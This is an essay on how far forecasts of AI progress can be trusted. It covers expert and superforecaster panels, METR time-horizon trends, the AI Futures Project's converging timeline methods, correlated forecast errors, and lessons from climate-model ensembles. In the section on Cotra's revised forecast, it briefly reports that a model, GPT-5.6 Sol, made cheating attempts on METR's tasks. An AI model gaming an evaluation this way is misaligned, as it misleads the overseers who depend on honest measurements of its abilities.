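Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also includes about 60 superforecasters, and has put the same questions to some 1,400 members of the public. Few of the questions have resolved so far. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the clearest early miss, which was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years early.

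The miss was smaller than the percentages make it look. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The panel also disagreed a lot, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

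The three medians are similar even though they come from very different kinds of people, perhaps because each group roughly doubled the same starting figure. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate. At AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months, it would reach about 6 hours.

The groups' agreement about 2026 also didn't extend to later years. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Yet the public's median for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, which would need fewer than one and a half doublings to reach eight. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, since no one person need hold all of them, but these suggest that many people adjusted the 2026 figure from the baseline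 and answered the eight-hour question in some other way.

In 2025 the institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. When it asked the same people again in 2026, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. But 74% of participants changed their answer by no more than a point, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more, so the news of those nine months did not move everyone in the same direction.

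Later waves are about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives. Most of these forecasts will take years to check.

### A question that nobody could read the same way

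One of the panel's first questions shows how a questionnaire can create an error that every respondent shares. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then say that each description best matched reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

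Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Asha is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, because some minority will always be enthusiastic. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that the whole panel chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 23%, although Asha is sure that most panelists will choose a slower scenario. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report. Notes on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, also record the correction.

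Correcting the wording of the results couldn't change what people had answered. One critic thought even the slow scenario was close to AGI, because in it AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. There was no option for less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. So two people could choose the same scenario while expecting very different amounts of progress.

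If the descriptions made the middle scenario seem like the normal case, they would have moved many answers in the same direction. Such effects can be enormous. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million. Extinction estimates are an extreme case, but they show why two groups who filled in the same form are not fully independent sources.

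### Cotra's revised forecast for 2026

Individual forecasters can also learn within weeks that they were too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating METR's long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up.

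In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and raised her guess to over 100 hours. Reaching her original figure would now take only one more doubling in ten months. She knew that METR's estimate was shaky, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

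Although she has revised her January forecast, it is not yet clear that it was wrong, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends on how METR counts the model's cheating attempts. The horizon is less than half of her January median if they count as failures, and well above her new guess if they count as successes. Which of her forecasts looks better may therefore depend on the scoring rule as much as on the models, and anyone else who forecast the same figure faces the same problem.

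### What a shared direction of error can prove

A forecaster's error on a question can be split into parts:

error of forecaster i on question q = b + s_q + u_iq

Here b is the group's standing bias, s_q is the error everyone shares on question q because of a surprise such as Minerva's result, and u_iq is the individual's own error. Averaging over forecasters reduces only u_iq. Distinguishing b from s_q requires the results of many questions with unrelated surprises.

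The four AI questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show how much this matters. Each group's percentages can be read as the chance it gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four together would be the product of these percentages, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the specialists. The superforecasters' figure would then be overwhelming evidence that they expected too little progress.

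But better language models helped with all four tasks. In the extreme case, a single advance would produce all four results, and their joint chance could be as high as the lowest of the separate chances, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but the specialists may just have been unlucky once. Four questions that resolve in the same year, after the same new models, should count as closer to one test than to four.

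Readers can also count the same surprise more than once. Minerva's jump on MATH was a single surprise, but it appears in Steinhardt's contest, the first stage of the institute's tournament, Cotra's review and the review by Sarma and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues also write that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's experiment. But for the first year, the evidence about experts was informal, consisting of Steinhardt's own reaction and conversations with colleagues, none of whom had registered a forecast.

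Other evidence shows the same lean. Grace repeated her survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Cotra notes that the experts expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay, but it took only months. This too concerns language models in 2022 and 2023. After that, the direction is less consistent. Steinhardt and Metaculus were close for 2023, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the medians of the AI Digest survey were also mostly close. The panel then underestimated LiveCodeBench Pro.

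This makes it risky to correct a new forecast by adding the average error of old ones. Someone who had seen the MATH results and raised every later forecast by 38 points would have done very badly. Forecasters also read about their mistakes. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmarks up to then, but he expected that its users had already learned from this to some extent. For now, the record supports a modest correction towards faster progress in forecasts for new benchmarks with low scores, and hardly any correction in forecasts of robustness, hardware or economic effects.

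### Measuring correlation between individuals

Group medians can show which way a group was wrong, but not how strongly its members' errors move together. For that, one needs the same people's forecasts on many questions. (A standing bias doesn't raise this correlation, because it is the same on every question.)

Several projects have collected forecasts from individuals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on Grace's first survey, pointed out that the survey's many milestones for the following decade could be used to check how reliable each expert was.

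| Data | Individual forecasts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 expert survey | Yes | Milestones with dates, some open to interpretation |
| Steinhardt's contest | Published results are for the Hypermind crowd | Four benchmarks |
| Metaculus AI tournament | Published analysis uses the combined forecast | Cannot show correlation between users |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 people | 38 resolved questions, few of them about AI |
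| AI Digest survey | 413 people on its leaderboard | 11 questions about a single year |
| LEAP | The same panelists over many waves | Few resolved questions so far |
| ForecastBench | People and AI models | Mostly not about AI progress |

The number of questions matters more than the number of people when estimating how correlated forecasters' errors are. Suppose two participants' errors have a measured correlation of 0.5. With 38 unrelated questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.71. With only the four AI questions, it runs from −0.89 to 0.99, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. The tournament's 169 participants form more than 14,000 pairs, but every pair faces the same four outcomes, so averaging over pairs can't make up for having so few questions.

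*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gets round the shortage by generating questions automatically. These questions can show how alike forecasters are in general, but two people whose errors are unrelated on elections or share prices may still both start from METR's chart when they forecast AI. LEAP is probably the best prospect because it asks the same people about AI every month. It will be more useful if the institute spreads the resolution dates over several years and asks about hardware, revenue and employment as well as benchmarks.

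Even a precise figure for short-range questions might not apply to AGI dates. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour any position on those risks.

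## When several methods give the same date, is that confirmation?

Nobody can yet measure how correlated the errors in AGI dates are, so some forecasters look for reassurance in agreement between methods. But a survey, a prediction platform and a model of computing power could all give similar dates and still be wrong.

### A common move towards earlier dates

Sarma and colleagues make a careful version of this argument. They say that forecasts from surveys, platforms and computing-based models have all moved earlier, and that this consistency "strengthens the signal", but they don't claim that the methods agree on a date. With newer data, for example, models like Biological Anchors give central dates of around 2030 instead of 2040. Forecasts have also moved earlier under different definitions. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

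Forecasts that move in the same direction are weaker evidence than forecasts that agree on a date, because a single piece of news can move them all. Prediction markets often shift after a major model release. The 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT's release and the 2023 survey after it, so the researchers surveyed may have been reacting to much the same news as the Metaculus users. If so, treating the two shifts as separate evidence would count that news twice.

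The computing-based models are more plausibly independent. Their dates changed because computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew faster than Cotra had assumed, and researchers can measure both without relying on anyone's impression of chatbots. But growth in computing power is also part of the reason chatbots improved. Methods with unrelated errors would also move together if AI really were getting closer, so the common shift is better evidence that something real happened than that any of the new dates is right.

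Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical about investment, partly because companies' forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. They also point out that a few very large companies hold much of the capital and have few comparably attractive ways to invest it, so how much they spend may partly reflect the structure of the market. They suggest that decision-makers study the picture of technological change behind each forecast instead of averaging the forecasts as if they were independent.

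### Three ways to date the automated coder

The AI Futures Project made a stronger claim in August 2026, that different methods agreed on a date. Its dates for the automated coder were only slightly earlier than in its April update, but the team felt somewhat more confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was struck that three methods had given him basically the same answer "independently".

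All three methods estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the project's model then calculates when the leading company will have that much. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for better software, so an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given ability doubles the effective compute.

The oldest method uses METR's time horizons. The forecaster relates horizons to effective compute, chooses the horizon an automated coder would need (if any finite horizon is enough), and extends the curve to that point. The result depends heavily on how much easier each doubling is than the last. When one reader assumed that doublings get no easier, the December 2025 version of the model gave 2042.

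The second method uses coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates the speed-up minus 1. In the simplest version, if the speed-up is now U, the automated coder needs a speed-up of V, and the extra speed doubles every D months, the wait in months is:

D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

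Kokotajlo's median values are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The next table counts from August 2026 and shows how the result changes with other figures from the evidence he considered.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months (Kokotajlo's median) | May 2028 |
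| 2 | 3.5 months (Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.7 (the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for AI research work as a whole) | 5 months | August 2028 |
| 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | April 2030 |

METR thinks its study underestimated the speed-up, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In the staff surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's own capability index. For the adjustment in the second row, the project therefore treated the model as if Anthropic had released it when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

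The third method is based on revenue. The project models the leading AI developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the ECI; so far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue that company will have when it first builds an automated coder. The project expects revenue growth to slow, and uses a median rate of five to seven times a year. If the guess is 20 times today's revenue and revenue grows sixfold a year, the company gets there in about 20 months, around April 2028. If the guess is 100 times, it takes about 31 months.

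### What the three methods share

The same model turns each method's requirement into a date. It projects how fast computing power will grow, how fast software will improve and how much AI will speed up AI research. Some of its input data was last updated in December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, now expects more investment than he did then. If he is right, all three dates will be too late. They will be too early if companies build data centres more slowly than the model assumes. For every method, the model also uses the estimate of today's coding speed-up to work out how much AI adds to human programmers' work.

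An error in the ECI's growth rate would mostly cancel out, so the index is a less serious shared source of error than it looks. The project assumes that the ECI is rising by 15 points a year. If the true figure were 12, the revenue curve would show a tenfold increase for every 12 points instead of every 15, but the ECI would also be rising more slowly, so the date would stay the same. The error cancels only while progress continues at its current pace. It also doesn't cancel in the adjustment for Claude Mythos Preview, which depends on how far ahead of trend that model was.

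The heavy use of data from Anthropic is harder to dismiss. The speed-up method uses surveys of its staff, the revenue method involves a close look at its sales, and its models have had some of the longest time horizons. If Anthropic had an exceptionally good year that it can't repeat, its models would have longer horizons, its staff would work faster and its customers would pay more. Even if every measurement were correct, extrapolating from them would make all three dates too early. Halstead mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. The project allows for some of this by assuming slower revenue growth and adjusting the survey figures.

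Kokotajlo chose the values for all three methods. He says he guessed them without working out the resulting dates in his head. The team tried not to look at results beforehand, but acknowledges that it may have subconsciously preferred values that confirmed its existing views. It also discloses that Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before he set his own values for that method.

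Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both felt that the true figure was longer than the surveys implied. In the simple version, this moves his date from November 2027 to May 2028. If the results Lifland had seen influenced his sense of the doubling time, they may have indirectly influenced Kokotajlo's estimate too.

Even an honest forecaster who does no arithmetic can produce agreement in this way. Suppose she already expects the automated coder in 2028. If she is asked how much revenue the leading company will have when the coder arrives, she will probably picture that company in 2028. The revenue method will then return a date near 2028 because she based her revenue estimate on that year.

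### What the agreement can rule out

The main measurements are largely separate, though. METR measures time horizons by running models on a fixed set of tasks, the estimates of speed-up come from programmers, and revenue depends on what customers pay. A loophole in METR's tasks doesn't increase revenue, staff who exaggerate how much AI helps them don't lengthen the measured time horizons, and a price war could cut revenue without affecting the other two measures.

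Agreement is therefore some evidence against a large error in only one of the three methods. If METR's horizons were ten times too long, for example, correcting them would probably move the first date by a year or so and barely change the other two. The methods also have different weak points. The date from time horizons depends heavily on whether doublings get easier, which matters much less for the speed-up method.

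### Two methods that moved together

The project's earlier work shows that two methods can agree and both need a large revision. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provided the dates behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast.

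Their first method extended METR's time horizons. The second estimated when AI would roughly match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then added time for each way real work is harder, such as large codebases and the lack of quick feedback. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used the second method.

| Forecaster | Time horizons | RE-Bench and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 |
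| Lifland, April 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland, May 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | None | 2032 |

Each forecaster's median differed by at most a year between methods, but medians from the second method differed by up to five years between forecasters. When Lifland updated the model in response to feedback, both his median dates became two years later and stayed one year apart. The methods agreed as closely on the May dates as on the April ones, so their agreement gave equal reason to trust either set.

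The two methods shared several parts, including an estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in this part. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research should have run 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had made the median date about nine months too early. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods, and its dates for full automation of coding were three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point.

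A shared assumption can also make people agree when their other inputs are far apart. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of about 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it needed ten years, but both got a median of 2027 from the first method. They gave 40% to 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take:

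4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

However large n gets, the total never exceeds 45 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, and leaving out the other adjustments, the waiting times are:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, an 80-fold disagreement about the threshold horizon changes the date by only eight months. Because the curve makes the threshold nearly irrelevant, the two men's disagreement about it adds little to the significance of their matching medians. One critic replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland agreed that this was unreasonable. The project later argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon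 should also lengthen the first doubling.

### Was METR's speed-up counted twice?

METR had reported that time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster figure both to justify a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and as a reason to think doubling times would keep shrinking. Separately, they assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research.

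The same data can be used to estimate both the starting rate and the acceleration, since a curve has both a slope and a bend. A reader who had examined the code raised a more serious objection. He argued that if AI was already speeding up research, that alone could explain why horizons had started to double faster. Citing the faster doubling as evidence for a second kind of acceleration would then count the same speedup twice.

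Whether he was right depends on how much AI had sped up research by early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to assume about 10%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to about 6.4 months and leave most of METR's change unexplained. But the bug also affected past years. When another critic ran the code backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. This would shorten seven months to 4.2, which would already explain most of the change. His charge therefore fits the published code much better than the model they intended.

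Lifland replied that the two kinds of acceleration are separate processes and that a forecast should allow for both. The project later conceded that METR's recent speed-up was not strong evidence for the accelerating curve and said it relied more on conceptual arguments. The main one is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would probably have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level by some finite date, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. This argument doesn't use METR's speed-up, so it avoids the double counting. But it gives little guidance on when the acceleration starts, which matters a great deal for a date as close as 2027.

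Kokotajlo also said that METR's graph had not influenced the team's timelines, because they had formed their views and mostly finished writing *AI 2027* before METR published it. If so, they didn't take their date from the graph and then cite the graph in support of it. But it also means that people who already thought 2027 plausible chose the settings for a method that then gave 2027. The graph was new evidence, but the match between the method's result and their earlier view was weaker evidence than it would have been if outsiders had chosen the settings.

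A similar problem came up in August 2026. The model had assumed that AI was progressing only as fast as it would without help from AI. As that help grew, it became part of the trends the project was measuring, so the model would have counted it twice and made the dates too early. The project corrected this before publishing. Because the mistake was in the shared model, comparing the three dates would have been a poor way to find it.

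### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Kokotajlo relied on what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that agreement between different kinds of sources confirms a hypothesis more than agreement between similar ones, if all else is equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis isn't always true.

A simplified version of their model shows why. A source is reliable with probability r, in which case it answers yes exactly when the hypothesis is true. Otherwise it answers at random, with probability a of a yes. If two separate sources both answer yes, the likelihood ratio is:

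[(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)]²

If the same source is asked two questions that both test the hypothesis, and answers yes both times, it is:

(r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)

The second ratio is larger whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than one half. When a is small, a source that answers at random will rarely say yes twice. A second yes therefore suggests that the source is reliable, which makes its first answer more credible too. Two separate sources can't provide evidence of each other's reliability in this way.

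In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau questioned the assumption that an unreliable source answers at random. It may instead be biased and give the same wrong answer every time, in which case asking it again adds nothing. The table compares the cases for a reader who starts at 50%, with r and a both at 10%.

| Evidence | Reader's new probability |
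|---|---|
| One yes | 68% |
| Two yeses from separate sources | 82% |
| Two yeses from one source that answers at random when unreliable | 92% |
| Two yeses from one source with a fixed bias when unreliable | 68% |

Claveau found that, among biased sources, completely independent ones confirm a claim more strongly than completely dependent ones. Between these extremes, more independence doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. For example, suppose two sources are either both reliable or both unreliable, but give unrelated answers when they are unreliable. If both answer yes, the reader's confidence in the claim rises to 92%, which is higher than if the sources were fully independent.

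### What could have broken the agreement

How much the agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods confirms depends on what dates they would have given if something had been wrong. Some faults would have scattered the dates. If time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue had nothing to do with the arrival of an automated coder, the three dates would have had little reason to be close. For three random dates, each equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-year window, the chance that all three fall within a fraction f of the window is 3f² − 2f³, so they would be within a year of one another only about 3% of the time. The agreement is therefore decent evidence against this possibility, though a revenue date of 2035 would have been evidence for it.

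Other faults, like Claveau's fixed bias, would have moved the dates together. If the forecaster's expectations had confined all three dates to the same two years, they would have fallen within a year of one another half the time. An error in the shared projection of computing power could make all three dates years too early without widening the gaps between them. The three methods' results could not have revealed this error, because all of them would have contained it.

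Agreement is also easy to find after the fact. Kokotajlo made a fourth comparison, based on how quickly events were following the *AI 2027* scenario. At about 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028, which he called another "interesting convergence" with the other methods. But the project estimated the speed at 70% to 90%, so the closer match relies on a figure outside that range. The comparison also uses the project's estimates of how much AI speeds up research, so it overlaps with the other three.

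Having other people choose the settings would have been a harder test. FutureSearch's date of 2032 shows how much that can matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland can use the same three methods, but the gap between their median dates for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has stayed about the same. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

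The three forecasters also drew different conclusions from the model. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's results because the methods agreed, and he moved his date one month earlier. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, partly because of unknown problems, and reduced it to 60%. Lifland had made the same kind of correction in 2025, when he chose 2030 although one of his models gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

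## How can the diversity of evidence behind forecasts be assessed?

The AI Futures Project published its model and explained its settings, so outsiders could see what Kokotajlo's three methods had in common. Most forecasts come with far less detail. Readers can still use five checks to assess how much separate evidence lies behind a group of forecasts, though each check misses something.

### Five checks on a group of forecasts

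The easiest check is to trace every figure in a forecast to its producer and note its date, edition and funder. If one forecast cites Epoch AI and another cites METR, they share a single source if the Epoch AI page copies METR's numbers. Tracing also reveals outdated figures, such as the old Cybench score in the AI Digest briefing. It can't reveal evidence that forecasters don't disclose, so a survey should ask respondents which two or three pieces of evidence influenced them most. Tracing also misses shared assumptions, such as the assumption that success on automatically scored tests carries over to ordinary work, because hardly anyone would list them as sources.

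Removing each source in turn and recomputing the forecast shows how much each one matters, which a list of sources doesn't. Suppose a forecaster arrives at 2032 by averaging three dates: 2029 from METR's time horizons, 2030 from AI companies' revenue and 2037 from interviews with managers. Removing the interviews would change her forecast most, even if she mentions them only in passing. It would make the forecast two and a half years earlier, while removing the time horizons would make it a year and a half later and removing revenue would make it a year later.

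To check how much a forecast depends on one source, a forecaster can remove that source and recalculate, but she also has to remove anything derived from it. If she uses a date that a newsletter took from METR, deleting only METR's own figure leaves METR's influence in the result. The check works best on models with published code, because people can't forget a chart they have seen and may guess badly at what they would have believed without it. It can't detect errors in the remaining inputs, such as the projection of computing power that all three of Kokotajlo's methods use.

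Comparing forecasts just before and just after an announcement can reveal sources that forecasters don't disclose. This requires forecasts from the same people on both dates, and from a few weeks without major announcements for comparison. If a group's forecasts suddenly shift in the same direction, its members have probably reacted to the same news. Their reaction may be reasonable, since people with separate evidence should also shift in the same direction after a real advance.

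A correction is a better test of whether a forecaster relies on a source than an announcement is, because it changes a published number without changing anything about AI. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the date at which a simple extrapolation reaches a one-month time horizon moved about six months earlier. If a forecaster's date for a similar milestone moved by about six months soon afterwards, and nothing else explains it, she was probably relying on METR's trend. METR's March correction was too small for this test, because it moved dates by six weeks at most and many people forecast in whole years.

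Once enough questions have resolved, researchers can measure the correlation between forecasts' errors directly. This detects shared errors whatever their cause, including assumptions that nobody mentioned. But a precise estimate requires many questions. Even with 200 unrelated ones, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The correlation also does not detect a bias that is the same on every question, and it may not apply to forecasts that look much further ahead.

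Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, estimate how much information forecasters share from the way their forecasts rise and fall together across questions. Their method can be used before any question resolves. They tested it on probabilities of political events from a large forecasting project and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. On both datasets, their way of combining the forecasts did noticeably better than the standard averages. A panel such as LEAP, which puts many questions to the same people, could use the method now. However, the method assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, so it can't detect when the whole panel expects too little progress on every question.

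Organisers can also collect everyone's forecasts and reasons in private before any discussion, to see how much people agreed before they influenced each other. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Giberson summarises a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people saw what others had predicted. Their later predictions tended to be closer together, but the average was no more accurate.

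Collecting forecasts privately doesn't show whether people had already learned the same wrong thing. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which members of a large audience guessed how many Roman emperors there had been. The average guess was 19.5, and the answer was 134. Stafford assumes that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember, which they would still have done if they had guessed privately.

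Discussion can also improve answers. Stafford compared individual answers with those that 280 groups of five agreed on after talking, and the average of the group answers was better. However, Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, note that most tests have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information first. A sensible compromise is to collect private forecasts, let people talk, collect a second set and publish both. If the second set is much closer together, the written reasons may show whether people learned a new fact or just moved towards the middle.

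### How climate scientists count their models

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. They usually average the results of many models, but the climate science blog RealClimate (2018) warns that a result common to all the models might reflect a shared error rather than the real world.

Researchers can look for shared errors by studying how models are related. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 climate models' code and found 12 main families. According to the science magazine Eos, the researchers concentrated on the code for the atmosphere because the treatment of clouds probably causes most of the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Weighting every model equally gives large families too much influence. When Kuma and colleagues weighted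 the models by family instead, two successive generations of models disagreed less about how much the planet will warm.

This is similar to tracing the inputs of AI forecasts, and neither requires knowing the outcomes. The METR researcher's forecast and Anthropic's would belong to one family because both extend METR's series.

The other way is to compare the models' errors. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) checked how well 24 models reproduced the climate of 1979 to 1999. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, they mapped where each model was wrong. They then removed the error pattern that all the models had in common and measured how strongly the remaining error maps correlated with one another.

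One of their two methods turns these correlations into an effective number of models using eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation each separate error pattern accounts for:

M_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

M_eff equals M when the M models' errors are unrelated, because all the eigenvalues are equal, and falls to 1 when the errors are identical, because only one eigenvalue is above zero. This method gave an M_eff of about 7.5 for the 24 models, and the other method gave about nine. A 25th model would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

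Nine pairs of models still had clearly similar errors after the common pattern was removed, and their documentation suggests a shared research centre or shared code. But Pennell and Reichler also found similarities across all the models, which tracing shared code alone would miss. Similarly, two forecasters of AI progress may make the same mistake without having any source in common.

When Pennell and Reichler left in the common error, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four effective models. This is the more useful comparison for AI forecasts, because averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share.

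Even that figure is more generous than it looks. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula becomes M / (1 + (M − 1)r²). The effective-number formula for forecasts has ρ where this one has r², and squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. For 24 models to count as three or four, r must be about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 24 models would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The eigenvalue formula counts distinct patterns of error, which isn't the same as measuring how much averaging helps. (Averaging does help: RealClimate reports that the mean of all the models generally does better than any single model.)

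The comparison between climate models and AI forecasts fails mainly because climate scientists can check each model against decades of observations at every point on a grid. Nobody can map errors in this way for 20 forecast dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, but they also say that the field lacks resolved forecasts.

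Climate scientists have to assume that models with similar errors about the recent past will have similar errors about the future. The corresponding assumption for AI is larger: that forecasters who make similar errors about next year's benchmark scores will make similar errors about AGI. Researchers also can't inspect the experience that led a forecaster to pick a five-month doubling time, as they can inspect a climate model's code. And AI forecasters can read one another's predicted dates before they settle on their own.

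### When to average and when to extremize

A reader who has some idea of how much evidence the forecasters share can use that knowledge to combine their probabilities. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) propose the partial-information framework. They assume that each forecaster gives the right probability for the evidence she uses, so forecasts differ only because the evidence differs.

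In the paper's example, a basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip come up heads. Heads is certain with the two-headed coin and has a 1/2 chance with the fair one, so the odds that the coin is two-headed go from 1:1 to 2:1, and each forecaster says 2/3.

If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the best combined answer. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice. The fair coin would do that a quarter of the time, so the odds are 4:1 and the best answer is 4/5. The middle row covers a reader who doesn't know whether they saw the same flip.

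| Reader's chance that both saw the same flip | Best combined probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% (2/3) |
| 50% | 73% |
| 0% | 80% (4/5) |

Both forecasters say 2/3 in all three rows, so the ordinary average and the median are also 2/3 in every row. The reader can't tell from the forecasts alone which row to use, so she has to find out where the evidence came from.

Averaging generally suits forecasts that rest on the same evidence, while extremizing (moving the average probability closer to 0 or 1) suits forecasts that rest on different evidence. Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging predictions from people who work closely together and extremizing those from people who have deliberately studied separate sources.

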